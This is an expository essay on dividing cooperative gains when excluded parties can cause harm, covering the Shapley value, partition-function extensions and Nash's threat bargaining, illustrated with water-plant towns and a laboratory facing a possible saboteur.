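# How to divide credit and gains when excluded parties can still do harm

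## The Shapley value and what it assumes about those left out

Cooperative game theory studies people, firms or states that can make binding agreements. Much of it concerns how parties who can produce more together than apart should share the result. The most widely used rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It gives each party an average of what that party adds to the groups it might join.

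Measuring what a party adds to a group means comparing the group with and without it. This is simple when a party that stays out has no effect on anyone, but outsiders often do have an effect. A firm outside a cartel still sells in the same market, a country outside a climate treaty still emits, and a government outside another country's advanced AI project may help it, ignore it or try to wreck it. What each party adds then depends on what one assumes the outsiders would do, and game theorists have disagreed about that for about seventy years.

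### Coalitions and their worth

Kalai's *Games in Coalitional Form* (2007) illustrates the division problem with three towns, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Separate plants would cost them $20 million, $30 million and $50 million, or $100 million in all. One plant for all three would cost $80 million. Two towns could also share a plant, which would cost $40 million for E and W, $60 million for E and S, or $80 million for W and S. The towns should clearly build the single plant, but it is less clear how they should divide the $20 million it saves.

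A coalition is any group of parties that act together, and the grand coalition includes everyone. A characteristic function, written v, gives each coalition a number called its worth, which is the total it can secure for its members. Here a coalition's worth is the money it saves by building jointly. A single town saves nothing. E and W together save 10, and so do E and S. W and S save nothing, since building jointly would cost them 80, the same as building separately. All three together save 20.

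A single number can describe what a coalition is worth only if its members can transfer payoff among themselves. Game theorists call this assumption transferable utility, and Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes it as a money that moves payoff between any two players at a one-to-one rate. The assumption is harmless when towns split a bill, but more doubtful when safety or control over a technology is at stake, because cash may not make up for losing either.

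The parties also need to know what payoffs they would get if they failed to agree. These payoffs are called the disagreement point. In the two-party bargaining problem that John Nash posed in 1950, Kalai sets this point at the most each party can obtain on its own. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that point. With transferable utility, the product is largest when the gains are equal, so each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever cooperation adds.

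### The formula

Shapley's rule covers groups of any size. Picture the parties arriving one at a time, with every order of arrival equally likely. Each arriving party receives its marginal contribution, which is the change in worth that it brings to the coalition already assembled. Its Shapley value is its average receipt over all the orders. Three towns can arrive in six orders (figures in millions of dollars saved):

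| Order of arrival | E adds | W adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, W, S | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E, S, W | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| W, E, S | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| W, S, E | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| S, E, W | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| S, W, E | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 5 |

So E keeps 10 of the saving while W and S keep 5 each, which lowers their bills to 10, 25 and 45 respectively. E gets the most because there is no saving without it.

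In general, with n parties in the set N, the value of party i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, and the parties who come after i can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

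Shapley justified averaging over imaginary arrivals by showing that it is the only method that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the worth of the grand coalition. Symmetry requires equal shares for two parties who add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom requires that a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Additivity requires that a party's share from two unrelated projects taken together equals the sum of its shares from each.

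The towns show why these conditions suffice. Their saving of 20 is the sum of two savings of 10, one that appears whenever E and W are both present and one that appears whenever E and S are both present. S is a null player in the first, so it gets nothing from it, and symmetry splits the 10 evenly between E and W. By the same reasoning, E and S split the second evenly. Additivity lets us add these shares, which again gives 10 for E and 5 each for W and S. Every characteristic function is a sum of pieces like these, though some may be negative, so the conditions determine the division in every case.

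Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, uses a related decomposition that represents any such game as a set of facilities, each with a cost and a list of users. Dubey splits each facility's cost equally among its users and proves that the resulting totals are the Shapley values. When Dubey put the facilities problem to high-school students, fashion designers and politicians, they all proposed that split without knowing any game theory.

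Additivity is the axiom people find hardest to accept as fair. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, call it technically attractive but less plausible as a norm. The Shapley value can also be derived without it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, used a monotonicity condition instead, roughly that a party's share should not fall when its marginal contributions rise. Roger Myerson had already shown in 1980 that it is enough to combine efficiency with a condition called balanced contributions: if i leaves, j must lose exactly as much as i would lose if j left. The towns' shares meet this condition. If S dropped out, E and W would split a saving of 10, and E's share would fall by 5, from 10 to 5. If E dropped out, S's share would also fall by 5, from 5 to 0.

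### Simple counterfactual credit

A more obvious way to assign credit is to subtract the value of the world without a party from its value with that party. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) calls this difference counterfactual impact and collects cases where it gives wrong results. The towns are such a case. Removing E eliminates the whole saving of 20, and removing either W or S eliminates 10 of it. The three credits therefore add up to 40, but there is only 20 to share.

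The mismatch can also distort choices. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. All 15 units of the joint project depend on each person's money, so each can claim a credit of 15 for it and prefers that to a credit of 10. The pair then produce 15 units instead of 20. Shapley credit is 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so using it would lead them to fund the separate projects.

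Dividing the counterfactual credits by the number of claimants would fix that case, but it fails when the credits are too small. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each gets a counterfactual credit of zero. The Shapley value gives each half.

The Shapley value also depends, awkwardly, on who counts as a party. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in 500,000 more. If the state is one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the state is instead counted as ten bodies, all of them indispensable, the charity's value drops to about 45,000, even though nobody has acted differently.

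### A laboratory and an outsider

A smaller example lets us compare rules on one set of numbers. A laboratory earns 100 alone and 120 if an outsider joins its project. The outsider can join only by agreement, and joining costs it nothing and earns it nothing before any side payment. If it stays out, it can do nothing and get 0, or it can sabotage the laboratory, cutting the laboratory's earnings to 40. Sabotage costs the outsider 10 in variant A and earns it 15 in variant B.

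Suppose first that a party outside the coalition is idle. The laboratory alone is worth 100, the outsider alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 120. If the laboratory arrives first, it adds 100 and the outsider adds 20. If the outsider arrives first, it adds 0 and the laboratory adds 120. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 110 for the laboratory and 10 for the outsider. Nash's solution with the disagreement point at 100 and 0 gives the same division, because it splits the 20 units of gain equally. Simple counterfactual credit would give 120 to the laboratory and 20 to the outsider, which totals 140 although the project earns only 120.

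The division is 110 and 10 in both variants because the three numbers used to calculate it don't include sabotage. In variant B this is a problem for the laboratory, because the outsider is offered 10 but could earn 15 by refusing and doing damage.

McQuillin and Sugden (2018), in *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, point out that Shapley first presented the value as an estimate of what playing a game is worth to each player, and later, with the economist Martin Shubik, also as an account of fair division. They think that splitting the gain of 20 equally and leaving the first 100 alone is easier to defend as a forecast, because rational bargainers cannot threaten to withhold, or offer to provide, a payoff that someone will receive however the talks end. The split is open to dispute as a principle for a social planner. Either way, the argument protects the laboratory's 100 only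 if the laboratory would still earn 100 after the talks broke down, and the outsider decides whether it would.

### What "without" can mean

"Without the outsider" could mean that the outsider never existed, exists but does nothing, pursues its own interest, or attacks. Each meaning gives a different comparison, so a marginal contribution has no definite size until somebody chooses one.

The difference between a party that is idle and one that never existed matters when the party owns something. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a landlord who does no work but owns a cornfield, and any group of peasants without the landlord has a value of zero. With one peasant and a crop worth 12, the landlord and the peasant each get 6. This calculation assumes that the landlord is alive and the field is closed. If the landlord had never existed and the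 field had been open, the peasant could have raised the whole crop alone, so the landlord's marginal contribution and share would both be zero.

Casajus and colleagues give a market example in which the other meanings also give different results. Four firms with the same unit cost c sell the same good, and its price falls as their total sales rise. Three of them form a cartel. Measured in units of (A − c)², where A is the price at which nobody buys, the cartel would earn 1/4 if the fourth firm had never existed or if it existed but produced nothing. If the fourth firm sells for its own profit, the cartel earns 1/9. If the fourth firm flooded the market until the price fell to c, the cartel would earn nothing, and the fourth firm would give up its own profit of 1/9.

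Charitable funding raises a milder form of the same difficulty. In *Shapley values ii*, Sempere (2020) presents a donation puzzle in which the result of one party acting alone is marked as unknown, and finds that the Shapley values depend on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money.

For the laboratory and the outsider, the four meanings produce these payoffs in the absence of a deal:

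| Meaning of "without" | Laboratory, variant A | Outsider, variant A | Laboratory, variant B | Outsider, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider never existed | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| It exists and is idle | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| It pursues its own interest | 100 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| It attacks | 40 | −10 | 40 | 15 |

The laboratory's payoff differs between the variants only when the outsider pursues its own interest. A self-interested outsider sabotages the laboratory in variant B but not in variant A, where sabotage would lower the outsider's own payoff by 10.

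Textbook treatments usually avoid the choice by assuming it does not arise. Serrano notes that the standard model implicitly supposes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from achieving its worth. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, call coalitions that do not affect one another "orthogonal", and a single number per coalition is enough for these. The three towns fit this description because W's plant costs the same whatever E and S build. When coalitions affect one another, there are externalities, and a single number has to rest on a guess about what outsiders will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos list several guesses in use, including that outsiders will try to minimize the coalition's payoff, that each will act alone, and that all will unite in one bloc.

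As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) recount in *Cooperative strategic games*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined the worth of a coalition as the total its members can guarantee when everyone else works against them. For a single party, this is its security level. Shapley adopted this definition, and in 1967 still described v(S) as what a coalition can "assuredly win" whatever the other players do. On that definition, the laboratory is worth 40 alone. In variant A, where the outsider can guarantee itself 0 by staying idle, the cooperative gain grows to 80, and the same formula gives the laboratory 80 and the outsider 40. The idle reading, which produced 110 and 10, is therefore a choice about the formula's input, which the four axioms neither require nor forbid.

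Shapley had doubts about the worst-case figures from the start. Kohlberg and Neyman cite a complaint in the 1953 paper that these figures do not distinguish a threat that would hurt only its target from one that would also hurt its maker. If the outsider's cost of sabotage in Variant A rises from 10 to 1,000, sabotage would be irrational, yet the laboratory's security level is still 40 and the division is still 80 and 40. In 1967 Shapley made explicit that the worst threats against a coalition must cost the threateners almost nothing, or the numbers will be "too pessimistic". Variant A fails this condition, while Variant B meets it because the saboteur makes a profit.

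Later steps in the calculation cannot correct a bad figure in the characteristic function. Dubey draws attention to a forgotten axiom in Shapley's 1951 working paper, which holds that the value depends on a situation only through this function. Two situations with the same characteristic function must therefore have the same division, however different the parties' power to act against each other. Any belief about threats has to go into the function before the averaging starts, or into a different rule.

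### Four positions

Most of the proposals for dealing with outsiders who can do harm fall under one of four positions.

1. Count what a party adds to each coalition, using a partition function game, in which a coalition's worth depends on how everyone outside it is grouped.
2. Count the power to do damage toward a party's share, by averaging the threat powers of the coalitions it belongs to, where a coalition's threat power is the largest gap it can guarantee between its own total payoff and that of everyone else.
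3. Assume that outsiders will do whatever serves them once talks have failed, so that only a credible threat, one its maker would want to carry out after a refusal, affects the division.
4. Use a rule that gives threats no reward, such as the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction), under which a costless power to destroy other parties' payoffs earns nothing.

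## First position: count what a party adds, given how the outsiders are grouped

The first position keeps Shapley's averaging formula but changes the table that goes into it. In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed replacing the characteristic function with a longer table, in which a coalition can have a different worth for each way the parties outside it might group. A partition sorts all the parties into separate groups, and a coalition together with the partition it belongs to is called an embedded coalition. The longer table, called a partition function, gives every embedded coalition a worth. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley Value for Environments with Externalities*, mention treaties as a typical use, since the members' gain can depend on whether the countries outside form a union or act alone.

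Consider three parties, A, B and C:

| Coalition | Outsiders | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C separate | 60 |
| A | B and C united | 30 |
| B, or C | separate or united | 0 |
| A and B, or A and C | the third party alone | 90 |
| B and C | A alone | 20 |
| A, B and C | none | 120 |

The three earn most by cooperating, and the extensions of the Shapley value assume that they do so and share the 120. The other entries describe outcomes that never happen, but they determine how much each party adds.

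Such tables grow quickly. Three parties need ten numbers, compared with seven in a characteristic function, and six parties need 674, compared with 63. Filling in a table for six parties is still feasible. *Sharing the surplus* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2004) uses one from a computer model of climate agreements among the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world.

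### When does a party add nothing?

Shapley's efficiency, symmetry and additivity axioms carry over to the longer table almost unchanged. The null player axiom, under which a party that adds nothing gets nothing, is harder to extend. A party can now affect a coalition it never joins, by choosing whom to side with, and it is unclear whether that counts as adding something.

In a variant of the example, C produces nothing. A and C together earn 60, B and C together earn 0, and A and B together earn 90 with or without C. C's only effect is that when it sides with B, A earns 30 on its own instead of 60.

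Pham Do and Norde, in a 2007 paper, count a party as null if it earns nothing alone and adds nothing when it moves from standing alone into a coalition. C meets that definition, so it gets 0. Bolger in 1989, and later Macho-Stadler and colleagues, use a stricter definition, under which a party is null only if moving it from any group to any other leaves every coalition's worth unchanged. C doesn't meet this one, so its share no longer has to be zero, and two of the rules that use it give C 2.5 and 5 out of the 90. The definition therefore determines whether a party that produces nothing can earn a share because it can hurt someone.

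Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2013), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, proved that Shapley's four axioms again give a single division once marginal contribution is defined precisely, including where a party goes when it leaves a coalition.

### What to assume when A stays out

In the original example, only A's worth alone depends on what the outsiders do. Most extensions settle on one figure for it and then apply the ordinary Shapley formula. Let p be the weight that a rule puts on B and C uniting, so that A alone counts as 60 − 30p. A is equally likely to arrive first, second or last. It adds 60 − 30p if it arrives first, 90 if it arrives second and 100 if it arrives last, so its share is

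(60 − 30p)/3 + 90/3 + 100/3 = 83.3 − 10p

and B and C split the rest equally.

| Assumption about B and C | p | A's worth alone | A's share | B's and C's share, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay apart | 0 | 60 | 83.3 | 18.3 |
| Each case gets equal weight | 1/2 | 45 | 78.3 | 20.8 |
| They unite | 1 | 30 | 73.3 | 23.3 |

The first row is the rule that Pham Do and Norde proposed. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, derived it in a different way and named it the externality-free value. It evaluates each coalition as if every outside party stood alone and does not use the other entries in the table.

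The last row is the rule in McQuillin (2008), *The extended and generalized Shapley value*, which evaluates each coalition as if everyone outside it had united. *Steady Marginality* (2011) places these two rules at opposite extremes, because McQuillin's includes all the externalities from mergers among outsiders and the other includes none.

McQuillin derives the assumption that all the outsiders unite from a requirement called recursion, under which solving a game twice should give the same answer as solving it once. A value can describe what each group should expect before bargaining starts, for every way the parties might already be grouped. Those expectations form a new partition function, and applying the value to it should leave them unchanged.

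The externality-free value fails this requirement. If B and C have already united, they bargain with A as one party. Without a deal, A could get 30 and the pair could get 20, so they split the remaining 70 equally, which leaves A with 65 and the pair with 55. If A and B have united instead, the same reasoning gives them 105 and C 15. If we put these expectations into a new table, along with the shares of 83.3, 18.3 and 18.3 for parties who start separately, and apply the externality-free rule again, A's share falls to 78.3. A third round gives 75.8, and further rounds approach 73.3, the figure McQuillin's rule gives. McQuillin proved that many of the earlier extensions converge on this rule when applied repeatedly.

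It is reasonable to require recursion of a forecast of bargaining, since the forecast should not change when the parties bargain over it. It's less clear that someone who only wants to assign credit has to accept recursion. McQuillin also allows a more pessimistic reading, in which the theorem is an impossibility result showing that no rule with all these properties can use everything in the partition function.

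The middle row is the value that Macho-Stadler and colleagues proposed. They replace each coalition's several worths with a weighted average, then compute the Shapley value of the averages. For three parties, their basic axioms allow any p from 0 to 1, so they add an axiom called similar influence to fix the weights. In one game, party 1 can earn a given amount alone only if parties 2 and 3 are together, and in another, only if they are apart. Parties 2 and 3 have the same control over party 1's earnings in both games, so the axiom requires that they get the same payoffs in both. This forces p to be 1/2.

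With more parties, the weights match a random procedure called the Chinese restaurant process. The outsiders arrive one at a time. The k-th to arrive stays alone with probability 1/k, and otherwise joins the group of an earlier arrival picked at random. Three outsiders are all separate with probability 1/6 and all together with probability 1/3. Each of the three ways to pair two of them has probability 1/6. In 2005, Albizuri, Arin and Rubio proposed a different average that gives each of these five partitions a weight of 1/5. The two averages agree for three parties but not for four.

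Averaging accounts for how the outsiders are grouped but doesn't determine how to share the total. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2016), in *Values for Environments with Externalities*, combine it with several division rules. One of them, the equal surplus value, gives each party what it would earn alone and splits the remainder equally. If A would earn 45 alone, A gets 70 and B and C get 25 each.

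Roger Myerson's 1977 extension was the first, and it doesn't fit the formula above. It gives A only 63.3, and B and C 28.3 each, because it puts a weight of −1/3 on A's earnings when all three are separate. If those earnings rose from 60 to 90, A's share would fall by 10, to 53.3. McQuillin gives a similar case, in which three parties earn 1 together and nothing otherwise, so each gets a third. If one of them would instead lose 1 when nobody cooperated, Myerson's rule would raise that party's share to two-thirds, even though its position is worse. Several later writers developed new extensions because of this defect.

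### Leaving a coalition and joining another

The rules disagree about A's share because a party that leaves a coalition stops contributing to it and may then join someone else. De Clippel and Serrano separate these two effects. Suppose B leaves its coalition with A, which is worth 90. While B stands alone, A's worth is 60, which is 30 less than the pair's. They call this difference B's intrinsic marginal contribution. If B then joins C, A's worth falls by another 30, which they call the externality effect.

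They then assume that shares may depend only on intrinsic contributions. Only the externality-free value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and equal treatment of parties whatever their names. In the example, A's worth of 30 is not part of any intrinsic contribution by B or C, so their shares cannot depend on it. The three shares must add up to 120, so A's share cannot depend on it either.

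A weaker condition lets externalities affect shares within limits. It requires that a party's share not fall when the total effect of its departures (intrinsic loss plus externality) grows. De Clippel and Serrano show that each party's share must then lie between its Shapley values under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic assumptions about how outsiders will group. For A, the limits are 73.3 and 83.3, so Myerson's 63.3 is outside them.

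De Clippel and Serrano treat the externality-free share as a reference point, and the distance from it to each limit as the largest tax or subsidy that externalities could justify. On this view, A starts with 83.3, and the parties can argue about whether A should give up as much as 10 because B and C could unite against it. This helps organize the dispute, but it doesn't determine how large the transfer should be.

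Externalities do not always change the division. In another of their examples, any two of three parties can build a public good, and the third gets a benefit worth 9 without contributing. If the other two don't cooperate, it gets 0. The pairs are worth 12, 13 and 14, and all three together are worth 24. The externality-free shares are 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The averaging rule and McQuillin's rule give the same shares, because each party can gain the same amount from being left out and the effects cancel. If only the first party can benefit for free, its share is 7.5 when the other two are assumed to stay apart and 10.5 when they are assumed to unite. The assumption about outsiders affects the result when some parties gain or lose more than others from how the rest group themselves.

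### What it means to remove a party

Many arguments for the Shapley value compare a game with the smaller game that remains when someone leaves. With a characteristic function, deleting every coalition that contains the absent party gives the smaller game. A partition function has no entries for the smaller game. If C leaves, for example, we need A's worth when it faces only B, but the original table gives A's worth only when C stands alone (60) or joins B (30).

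Dutta, Ehlers and Kar (2010), in *Externalities, potential, value and consistency*, introduced restriction operators to fill this gap. These are formulas that build the smaller game from the entries in the larger one. An operator can keep the 60, keep the 30, or combine them. The paper focuses on path-independent operators, which give the same result whether B is removed before or after C.

Each path-independent operator leads to exactly one division of the total, through a number called the potential. Each game's potential is chosen so that a party's share equals the amount the potential falls when that party is removed. Suppose removing C means averaging the two entries, so that A is worth 45 against B. The potential is then 88.3 for the full game, 10 without A, and 67.5 without B or without C. This gives A a share of 78.3 and B and C 20.8 each, the same shares as the averaging rule.

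The 88.3 is also the expected total of what all the groups would earn if the three parties grouped themselves by the Chinese restaurant process. *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities* (2024), by Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, uses this fact to argue for the averaging rule. Among the rules whose potential is an expected total of this kind, only the averaging rule gives nothing to a party whose position never affects anyone. In the smaller game left after one party is removed, another party that had no effect on anyone may appear to have one, although its share remains zero.

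Removal also matters for balanced contributions, the fairness condition that i loses as much from j's departure as j loses from i's. Casajus and colleagues proved that, with the averaging operator, the averaging rule is the only efficient rule that meets this condition. In the example, A and C each lose 10.8 if the other is removed.

The same condition can also support the other rules if removal is defined differently. If a removed party stands alone, A and C each lose 8.3 under the externality-free value. If a removed party always sides with the remaining outsider, A and C each lose 13.3 under McQuillin's rule. All three divisions pass the fairness test under their own definitions of removal, so we can't use the test to choose between them without first choosing a definition.

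*Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities* (Huettner, 2026) makes the definition explicit by modelling the parties as a network, in which a party that withdraws cuts all its links and stands alone. When every party is linked to every other, requiring balanced contributions again gives the externality-free value.

Huettner's simplest example shows that even plain withdrawal can give a party leverage. Player 3 receives a dollar whenever players 1 and 2 are linked, and nobody earns anything else. If player 3 has no links, it keeps the dollar. If player 3 is linked to player 1, the balanced contributions condition splits the dollar equally among the three. Player 1 could withdraw from the network, which would break its link with player 2 and cost player 3 the dollar, and player 1 would lose nothing it had before the split. A rival condition, which considers only the effect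 of cutting the link between players 1 and 3, leaves the whole dollar with player 3.

### The case for letting credit follow contribution

A party can justify its share by pointing to its contribution, which the other parties can check. If B asks for 20 of the 120, it can point to the 30 that A gains by working with it and to the 20 that B and C could earn together. The parties can check every other claim against the same table. Macho-Stadler and colleagues argue that parties who first agree on general requirements can avoid bargaining over each case, and should accept the resulting division if the requirements seem reasonable to them.

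Leaving aside Myerson's version, these rules also give parties sensible incentives. When a coalition becomes more productive, its members' shares do not fall. McQuillin, following earlier work by Young, notes that a firm that assigned costs without this property would give its divisions perverse incentives. A party whose position makes no difference to any coalition gets nothing.

The longer table leaves out less than a characteristic function does. It can distinguish a party whose rivals would stay separate from one whose rivals would combine, and it can record benefits as well as damage. For example, a country that cuts emissions also helps countries outside the treaty, and a partition function shows how much. The externality-free value comes closest to the principle that people should be paid for what they produce, since it excludes any gain from siding with someone else's rivals. It gives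 C nothing in the altered example, where C's only power was to hurt A by siding with B.

### Who decides how the outsiders behave?

The table shows how much A loses when B and C unite, but not why. B and C might be small competitors who would merge, make a better product and win half of A's customers. Or they might be suppliers who could jointly withhold a part that A needs. Both cases can produce the same ten numbers, so every rule gives the same shares in both. Under McQuillin's rule, A gets 10 less than under the externality-free value. Many people would accept that reduction if it resulted from competition, but reject it if A had to give up the 10 to keep getting the part.

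The weights also don't depend on whether B and C would want to unite. In the example they earn 20 together and nothing apart, so they plausibly would. If they instead lost 20 by uniting, the externality-free value would give A 96.7, the averaging rule 91.7 and McQuillin's rule 86.7. Under the last two rules, A would still give up 5 or 10 because of an alliance that neither B nor C would want. The weight of 1/2 comes from an axiom about treating similar games alike, which has nothing to do with how likely the alliance is.

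One response is to use honest estimates of what outsiders will do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each coalition assign its own probabilities to the ways outsiders might group. The standard assumptions are special cases in which one grouping has probability one. They suggest, for example, that large blocs become less likely as the number of outsiders grows, because coordination gets harder. But they do not require the probabilities to match what outsiders actually choose, and they describe such beliefs as a rule of thumb for people who cannot work out the answer. In the A, B, C example, A loses 1 unit to B and C for every 10 percentage points of probability it assigns to their uniting, so B and C would gain from persuading A that an alliance was likely.

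The entries in the table depend on how the parties are assumed to act, as well as on how the outsiders are grouped. In the four-firm market that Casajus and colleagues use, one firm earns 1/25 if its three rivals act separately and 1/9 if they unite, in the same units as earlier. These figures assume that every firm or cartel maximizes its own profit. If the united rivals flooded the market instead, the single firm would earn 0 instead of 1/9.

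Self-interest may also keep some parties from joining. In the public good example the three shares are 7.5, 8 and 8.5, but anyone who stays out gets 9 if the other two cooperate. The first party, whose share is 7.5, does better on average by staying out if it thinks the chance that the others will cooperate is above five in six. It has good reason to think so, because the other two would earn 14 together and nothing apart. Eric Maskin argued in 2003 that a theory of value should therefore not assume that the grand coalition forms when outsiders benefit from other people's cooperation. McQuillin keeps the assumption because the Shapley value is mainly used to decide how the gains ought to be shared. That defence is reasonable when a judge can enforce the division, but weaker when the parties are free to leave.

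The limits of this position are clearest in the example of the laboratory and the outsider. With only two parties, the outsider has nobody else to join, so the partition function has no more entries than a characteristic function and all the extensions give the same answer. Someone still has to choose what to enter for the case of no deal, and the division depends on that choice. If the outsider is assumed to stay idle, the division is 110 and 10, as before. If the outsider is assumed to commit sabotage, it is 85 and 35 in variant A and 72.5 and 47.5 in variant B. In variant A, assuming sabotage raises the outsider's share by 25, even though carrying it out would have cost the outsider 10.

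## Second position: the power to do damage counts toward a party's share

With only two parties, the partition function left open what the laboratory would earn if the talks failed. Under the second position, the answer comes from working out what each side could threaten to do. This position treats the ability to hurt others as part of a party's bargaining strength, along with its money and skills, and assigns it a value.

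### The worst-case rule

The oldest rule of this kind applies Shapley's formula to von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst-case characteristic function. In symbols, that function is:

v(S) = max over x, min over y, of the total payoff to S

Here x is a joint plan for the members of S, y is a joint plan for all the others, and either plan may include random choices. In variant A, the laboratory can guarantee itself 40 and the outsider can guarantee itself 0, so this rule gave the laboratory 80 and the outsider 40. In variant B, the outsider can guarantee itself 15 by committing sabotage. Subtracting both guarantees leaves 65 to split equally, so the laboratory gets 72.5 and the outsider gets 47.5.

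Shapley doubted this function because it ignores the loss a threat causes its maker. Kohlberg and Neyman trace the error to the function letting a coalition use one strategy to protect itself and another to hurt its opponents. In variant A, the outsider's value of 0 is its payoff from staying idle, while the laboratory's value of 40 is its payoff when the outsider commits sabotage. The outsider cannot do both. If it stays idle, the laboratory earns 100, and if it commits sabotage, its own payoff is −10. The worst-case rule therefore credits the outsider for the damage without counting its own loss.

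Variant B doesn't have this problem, because sabotage is both the best choice for the outsider and the worst for the laboratory. The same is true of every constant-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory around such games, and they asked in their book whether this approach disregarded that a change of strategy can help both sides in other games.

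### Nash's variable threats

In 1953 Nash proposed a two-stage model of bargaining in which threats affect each party's share. In the first stage, each of the two parties declares what it will do if the talks fail. The payoffs they would get if both carried out their threats become the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties choose the joint plan with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

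Call the largest total s, and call the payoffs at the disagreement point π₁ and π₂. Player 1 gets π₁ plus half the gain, which simplifies as follows:

π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂)

Player 2 gets ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). The threats therefore affect the division only through the difference between the two payoffs, so a threat that would reduce both payoffs by the same amount does not change the division.

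Player 1 wants the gap to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Von Neumann's minmax theorem shows that such a game has a definite value, written δ. Player 1 has a strategy that keeps the gap at δ or more whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that keeps it at δ or less. The final shares are

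½s + ½δ for player 1, and ½s − ½δ for player 2.

In the running example, only the outsider has a choice of threats. In variant A, the gap is 100 if it stays idle and 40 − (−10) = 50 if it commits sabotage, so it threatens sabotage. The laboratory then gets half the total plus half the gap, 60 + 25 = 85, and the outsider gets 60 − 25 = 35. In variant B, sabotage reduces the gap to 40 − 15 = 25, so the shares are 72.5 and 47.5, the same as under the worst-case rule. In both variants, the parties run the joint project without sabotage, and the threat affects only how they divide the 120.

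Shapley published this formula in 1984. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai found it independently in 2013 and named the result the coco value, from "cooperative" and "competitive". It splits any two-player game into a cooperative part, where both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, where each receives half of its lead over the other. In variant A, the cooperative part is worth 60 to each party, and the competitive part is worth 25 to the laboratory and −25 to the outsider.

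Both sides may have threats, and the stronger position is not always obvious. An earlier version of Kohlberg and Neyman's paper has this game, in which player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 finishes 1 ahead of player 2 in both cells of the top row and 1 behind in both cells of the bottom row, so player 1 can guarantee a lead of 1 by threatening to play the top row. The largest total is 3, and Nash's solution gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. The worst-case rule gives them 1.5 each, because each can guarantee itself 0.

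### What a costly threat earns

Suppose that sabotage would cut the laboratory's earnings by D and cost the outsider c. The gap would fall from 100 to 100 − D + c, so the threat raises the outsider's share from 10 to

10 + ½(D − c)

By threatening sabotage, the outsider gains half the difference between the damage and the cost. If the cost is larger than the damage, the threat would lower its share, so it does better to declare that it will stay idle and get 10. The table keeps the damage at 60 and varies the cost.

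| Cost of sabotage to the outsider | Outsider's share, worst-case rule | Outsider's share, Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| −15 (a gain, variant B) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 (variant A) | 40 | 35 |
| 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

The two rules differ only when sabotage costs the outsider something.

Kohlberg and Neyman demonstrate the difference with a pair of two-by-two games. In the first, player 1 can play Up, which leaves most of the money with player 2, or Down, which destroys everything:

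| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The largest total payoff is 6. If player 1 could only play Up, player 2 would play Left and lead by 4, and the division would be (1, 5). The threat to play Down removes that lead, so Nash's solution is (3, 3). Player 1 would lose 1 from Down and player 2 would lose 5. The threat gains player 1 half the difference, which is 2.

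The second game differs only in that player 1 gets −1 instead of 0 when player 1 plays Down and player 2 plays Left. Player 2 would respond to the threat by playing Left, which would put player 1 behind by 1. The division changes from (3, 3) to (2.5, 3.5). The worst-case rule gives (3.5, 2.5) in both games, because player 1 can still guarantee 1 by playing Up and player 2 can guarantee only 0.

The earlier version of the paper has a case in which carrying out a threat would hurt the player making it more than the player it targets. Player 1 chooses between payoffs of (3, 3) and (0, 1), and player 2 has no choice. Choosing the second outcome would lower player 1's payoff by 3 and player 2's by only 2. The worst-case rule still counts this option in player 1's favor and gives (4, 2), whereas Nash's solution gives no weight to it and yields (3, 3).

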